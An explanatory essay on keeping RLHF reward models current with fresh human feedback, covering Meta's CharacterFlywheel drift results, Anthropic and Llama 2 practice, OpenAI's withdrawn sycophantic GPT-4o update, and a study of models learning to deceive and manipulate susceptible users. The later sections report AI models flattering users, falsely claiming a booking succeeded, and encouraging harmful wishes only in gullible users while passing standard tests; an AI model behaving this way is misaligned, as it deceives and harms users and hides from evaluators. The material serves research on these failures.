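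Even with weekly judgements, the reward model predicted larger improvements than the workers' choices showed. Much of the difference came from the conversations used for the predictions, in which other models had written the earlier turns and the policy added only the last reply. When workers compared two models, those models wrote every turn.

To collect data on harmful requests, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but rarely what a good answer looked like. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues argue that more data of this kind would not have helped much either, because a flat refusal already scored well. They planned to ask workers for the best reply instead.

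### Weekly batches for Llama 2

Meta used a similar routine for Llama 2, the family of language models it released in 2023. Workers compared responses in weekly batches, and Meta used these comparisons to train five successive versions of the chat model. Before each new round, the team collected comparisons of the latest model's responses, because distribution shift can quickly lower a reward model's accuracy. The team cited earlier research for this and didn't publish a measurement of the drop for Llama 2.

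The project's third version learned only from the newest samples, which were the best responses of the second version, and it became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. The team fixed this by adding back the best responses from all earlier versions. The team also kept older public comparisons in the reward model's training data and saw no harm from them.

### Testing dated reward models on later batches

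Meta has since published the measurement that was missing for Llama 2. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind the AI characters that users can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper appeared in March 2026 but covers work from 2024 and 2025. Meta built 15 versions of the model, and after the public launch in July 2024 it released a new one every three to six weeks. For each version, it collected new comparisons from trained annotators and ran RLHF again. The goal was to increase engagement, meaning how often and how much people used the characters.

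Annotators made static comparisons by reading an existing conversation and judging two candidates for the final reply. They made interactive comparisons by chatting with a character themselves and judging its replies as they went. Nie and colleagues saved four reward models from the last months of 2024, each trained on all the data up to its date, and tested each one on four batches of comparisons. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model picked the same reply as the annotator, first for static comparisons and then for interactive ones.

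| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

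Each pair has two replies, so random guessing would match the annotator 50% of the time. The September reward model did much better than that on its own static batch, but it matched the annotator only 56% to 58% of the time on later static batches. On later interactive batches, it was no better than chance or barely better. A policy trained on its scores in December would have received very little guidance about which replies the annotators preferred by then.

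The last column compares reward models of different ages on the same December pairs. The November model picked the annotator's choice in 61.9% of static pairs and 54.6% of interactive ones. After Meta added the December comparisons to the training data, these figures rose to 74.2% and 66.9%. The December pairs were therefore not too difficult for a reward model to learn from.

That conclusion depends on whether each reward model was tested on December pairs kept out of its training, which Nie and colleagues don't say. If it had already seen those pairs, some of the improvement could be memorization. Memorization can't have affected the low scores on later batches, because annotators hadn't yet made those comparisons when the reward model was trained.

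Accuracy on old batches did not fall. The December model scored 74.2% on the static September batch, compared with 72.5% for the model trained in September, and it also gained a few points on the interactive September batch. Every reward model was trained on both old and new comparisons, so these results show that the two could be combined. They do not show that a reward model would stay accurate on the old batches without training on the old comparisons. Nie and colleagues attribute the sustained accuracy to their annotation guidelines, which they kept as constant as they could.

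### Why accuracy fell

The September reward model's accuracy fell by about 15 points on the first new static batch, 25 days later, and then stayed almost level for the next ten weeks. A policy that changes a little with every version should instead make an old reward model steadily less accurate. The batches seem to have differed from one another regardless of age, and Nie and colleagues suggest that each captures fairly distinct preferences.

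Changes in the conversations are one possible explanation. Meta let characters create images on request in September 2024 and without being asked a few weeks later, so later batches may have included kinds of conversation missing from the September batch. The replies may have differed too. The team took some from a pool of models and produced others with instructions for rewriting a reply, and the paper doesn't report whether the mixture was the same in each batch. New annotators could have had a similar effect.

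Annotators may also have changed their minds about what makes a reply engaging, but the scores on old batches are evidence against a complete reversal. If annotators had started to reject what they used to approve, training on both sets of comparisons should have lowered accuracy on the older set. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a 70-billion-parameter reward model might recognise which period a conversation came from and apply that period's standard.

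A separate experiment suggests that using more recent conversations as prompts helps even without new judgements. Starting from the same model, the researchers trained one policy to continue recent conversations with users and another to continue users' conversations with earlier versions. In a test on real users, the first policy raised depth of engagement, which measures how much active users chat, by 10.6% compared with the second. It raised breadth, which measures how regularly people use the characters, by 1.6%. This was a single test, and the paper gives no margin of error.

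A model trained on recent conversations can also pick up the previous model's bad habits, because a language model tends to imitate the style of earlier turns. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so it could not reward them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. New labels for the reward model would not have stopped this, so the team now cleans up the conversations before training.

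Meta also tested whole versions on randomly chosen users, with a control group that kept the existing model. On each of the two measures of engagement, seven of the eight versions released after the launch scored higher than the control group, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The tests show that the whole process usually increased engagement, but not what would have happened with fixed labels, because the control group's model had also learned from refreshed feedback.

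### How to use held-out accuracy as a test

A developer can use the same kind of table to check whether a reward model needs new feedback. Before retraining, people compare a few hundred pairs of the current policy's responses. The developer measures how often the existing reward model agrees with them and compares this figure with the model's accuracy on older pairs that it didn't train on. With 400 comparisons in each set, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven points. A fall from 74% to 62%, like the difference between the last two reward models on the static December pairs, would be well above that.

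Mistaken or inconsistent labels make such a fall look smaller than it is. If a label matches people's true preference with probability $p$, and the reward model is right with probability $a$, the two agree with probability

$$ap + (1-a)(1-p)$$

A reward model and a human label agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each label is correct with probability $p = 0.8$, independently of the model's errors, a fall in the model's true accuracy from 90% to 70% appears as a fall in agreement from 74% to 62%. A perfect reward model would score 80%.

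Nie and colleagues found that testing a reward model against single judgements can hide much of its improvement. They had three annotators judge the same pairs, then compared a reward model trained on those judgements with one that was not. Against one annotator's choice per pair, picked at random, the trained model scored 60.2% and the other 59.0%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the scores were 71.0% and 66.8%. They could train on single judgements without much loss, but they needed agreement among several annotators to measure the improvement.

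A fall in accuracy can also mean that the choices have become harder. In Anthropic's project, the final reward model was trained on all three batches and scored 74%, 70% and 67% on test pairs from the first, second and third. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the quality of the replies, since the difference between two good replies is harder to see than the difference between a good and a bad one, though the third batch was also the smallest. Retraining helps to tell the two cases apart. If accuracy recovers on fresh pairs that the new reward model hasn't seen, the old one was missing something that a model could learn from the new labels.

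Meta's batches may have combined several changes. To find out what has changed, a developer would have to vary one thing at a time, as the following checks would.

| What people judge | What a fall in accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|
| Old pairs, judged again by today's annotators | The annotators or their standards have changed |
| The current policy's responses to old prompts | The policy has changed |
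| The old policy's responses to new prompts | The prompts have changed |

An average can also hide a systematic fault. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, trained a reward model on responses from other companies' models, including GPT-4, Llama and Mistral. It agreed with only 56% of people's choices between responses from the model the researchers wanted to train. The reward model had not been trained on that model's responses, so the mismatch was there from the start and did not come from labels going out of date. Still, the 56% is close to the score of Meta's September model on later static batches.

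When Kutalev and Markoff divided the pairs by length, they found that the reward model mostly relied on length, scoring longer responses higher. For summaries, it was right 72% of the time when people preferred the longer one but only 34% of the time, worse than chance, when they preferred the shorter one. A policy trained on its scores would learn to pad its summaries. If people preferred the longer summary in 78% of pairs, as they did in the training data, the overall accuracy would still look tolerable, at about 63%.

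### Warning signs that need no new labels

Some checks use only the feedback a developer already has. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained a policy on one model's scores and used the other only to evaluate it. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model. However, both halves came from the same previously collected data, so the two models could share some of the same errors, which this check would miss.

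Meta had a similar problem with the twelfth version of its model, released in November 2024. The reward model ranked this version's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of cases on conversations from the public, but in only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers. Among real users, depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model, even though they were refreshing their labels every few weeks.

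The developers now aim to keep the win rate predicted by the reward model below 65%. Their figures give this rule little support, since the eleventh and fourteenth versions exceeded the limit, at 66.5% and 68.1%, and both increased engagement substantially. The gap between the two kinds of conversation looks like a better warning. It was 27 points for the failed version and no more than 11 for any other version since the launch, but one failure isn't enough to establish how large a gap is dangerous.

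### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward model predicts people's choices, but not whether those choices are a good guide. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's own account of the update, which reached users on 24 and 25 April. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

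The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after a reply. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small shift in the weights of the signals can be enough to make training encourage flattery. Suppose a flattering reply scores −1 on the main signal and +2 on the thumbs signal. Weights of 80% and 20% give a total of −0.4, so training discourages flattery, but weights of 60% and 40% give +0.2, so training encourages it.

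OpenAI only partly blames the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data, and OpenAI says each change looked beneficial when tested separately. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is plausible but unproven that user feedback contributed.

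Fresh feedback failed again when OpenAI decided whether to release the update. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision. More thumbs-up ratings of the new model's responses would not have exposed the sycophancy, because training on such ratings had helped cause it.

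OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published first, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each release, and hold back a model that behaves badly even if users rate it highly.

Meta found related faults in the same kind of data. According to Nie and colleagues, users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night. A reward model trained on these presses learns to give pleasantries high scores. Users also seldom reward a clarifying question, even if it leads to the answer they praise later, so the reward model scores a long answer above a useful question. After these findings and the failure of the twelfth version, Meta did not train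 the policy directly on such signals. It used them only to help choose example replies for an earlier stage of training, and kept the annotators' comparisons as its main source of reward.

### Models that learn which users to manipulate

Some users may reward worse things than flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports what happens when a model learns from such users over several rounds. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and then became more likely to produce replies like the approved ones. Other language models played the users, because an experiment with real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

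In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users discussed problems such as drug use with the model as they would with a therapist. If they approved of replies that supported their harmful wishes, the model learned to encourage them. The original model had rarely behaved harmfully, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

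Repeated rounds of training on user feedback can make a rare reply common. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, users approve of it, and each round of training triples its frequency. The rate is 3% after one round, 27% after three and 81% after four. Each round strengthens the fault even though the feedback is always collected on the latest policy.

Most people wouldn't approve of such advice from a therapist, so Williams and colleagues also tested this setting with only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. This makes the problem hard to find. Reviewers who read 100 randomly chosen conversations from such a system would have a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible users. The model also scored no differently from the original on standard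 tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The remedies worked only in part. Mixing in older, fixed data about safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task it led to subtler deception. The model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk users out of the trip.

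These results show that training on user feedback can produce harmful behaviour, but they don't measure how often this happens in real products. The researchers designed the settings to reward bad behaviour, and they call one setting unrealistic. In the main experiment with 2% susceptible users, the descriptions hinted at which users were gullible, although the researchers report that the model could learn to target users without these hints. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour in follow-up tests.

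Paid annotators can be misled too, but Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it can't target the most susceptible ones. This protection is weaker when annotators hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's workers and some of Meta's did, because their messages give the model information about them.
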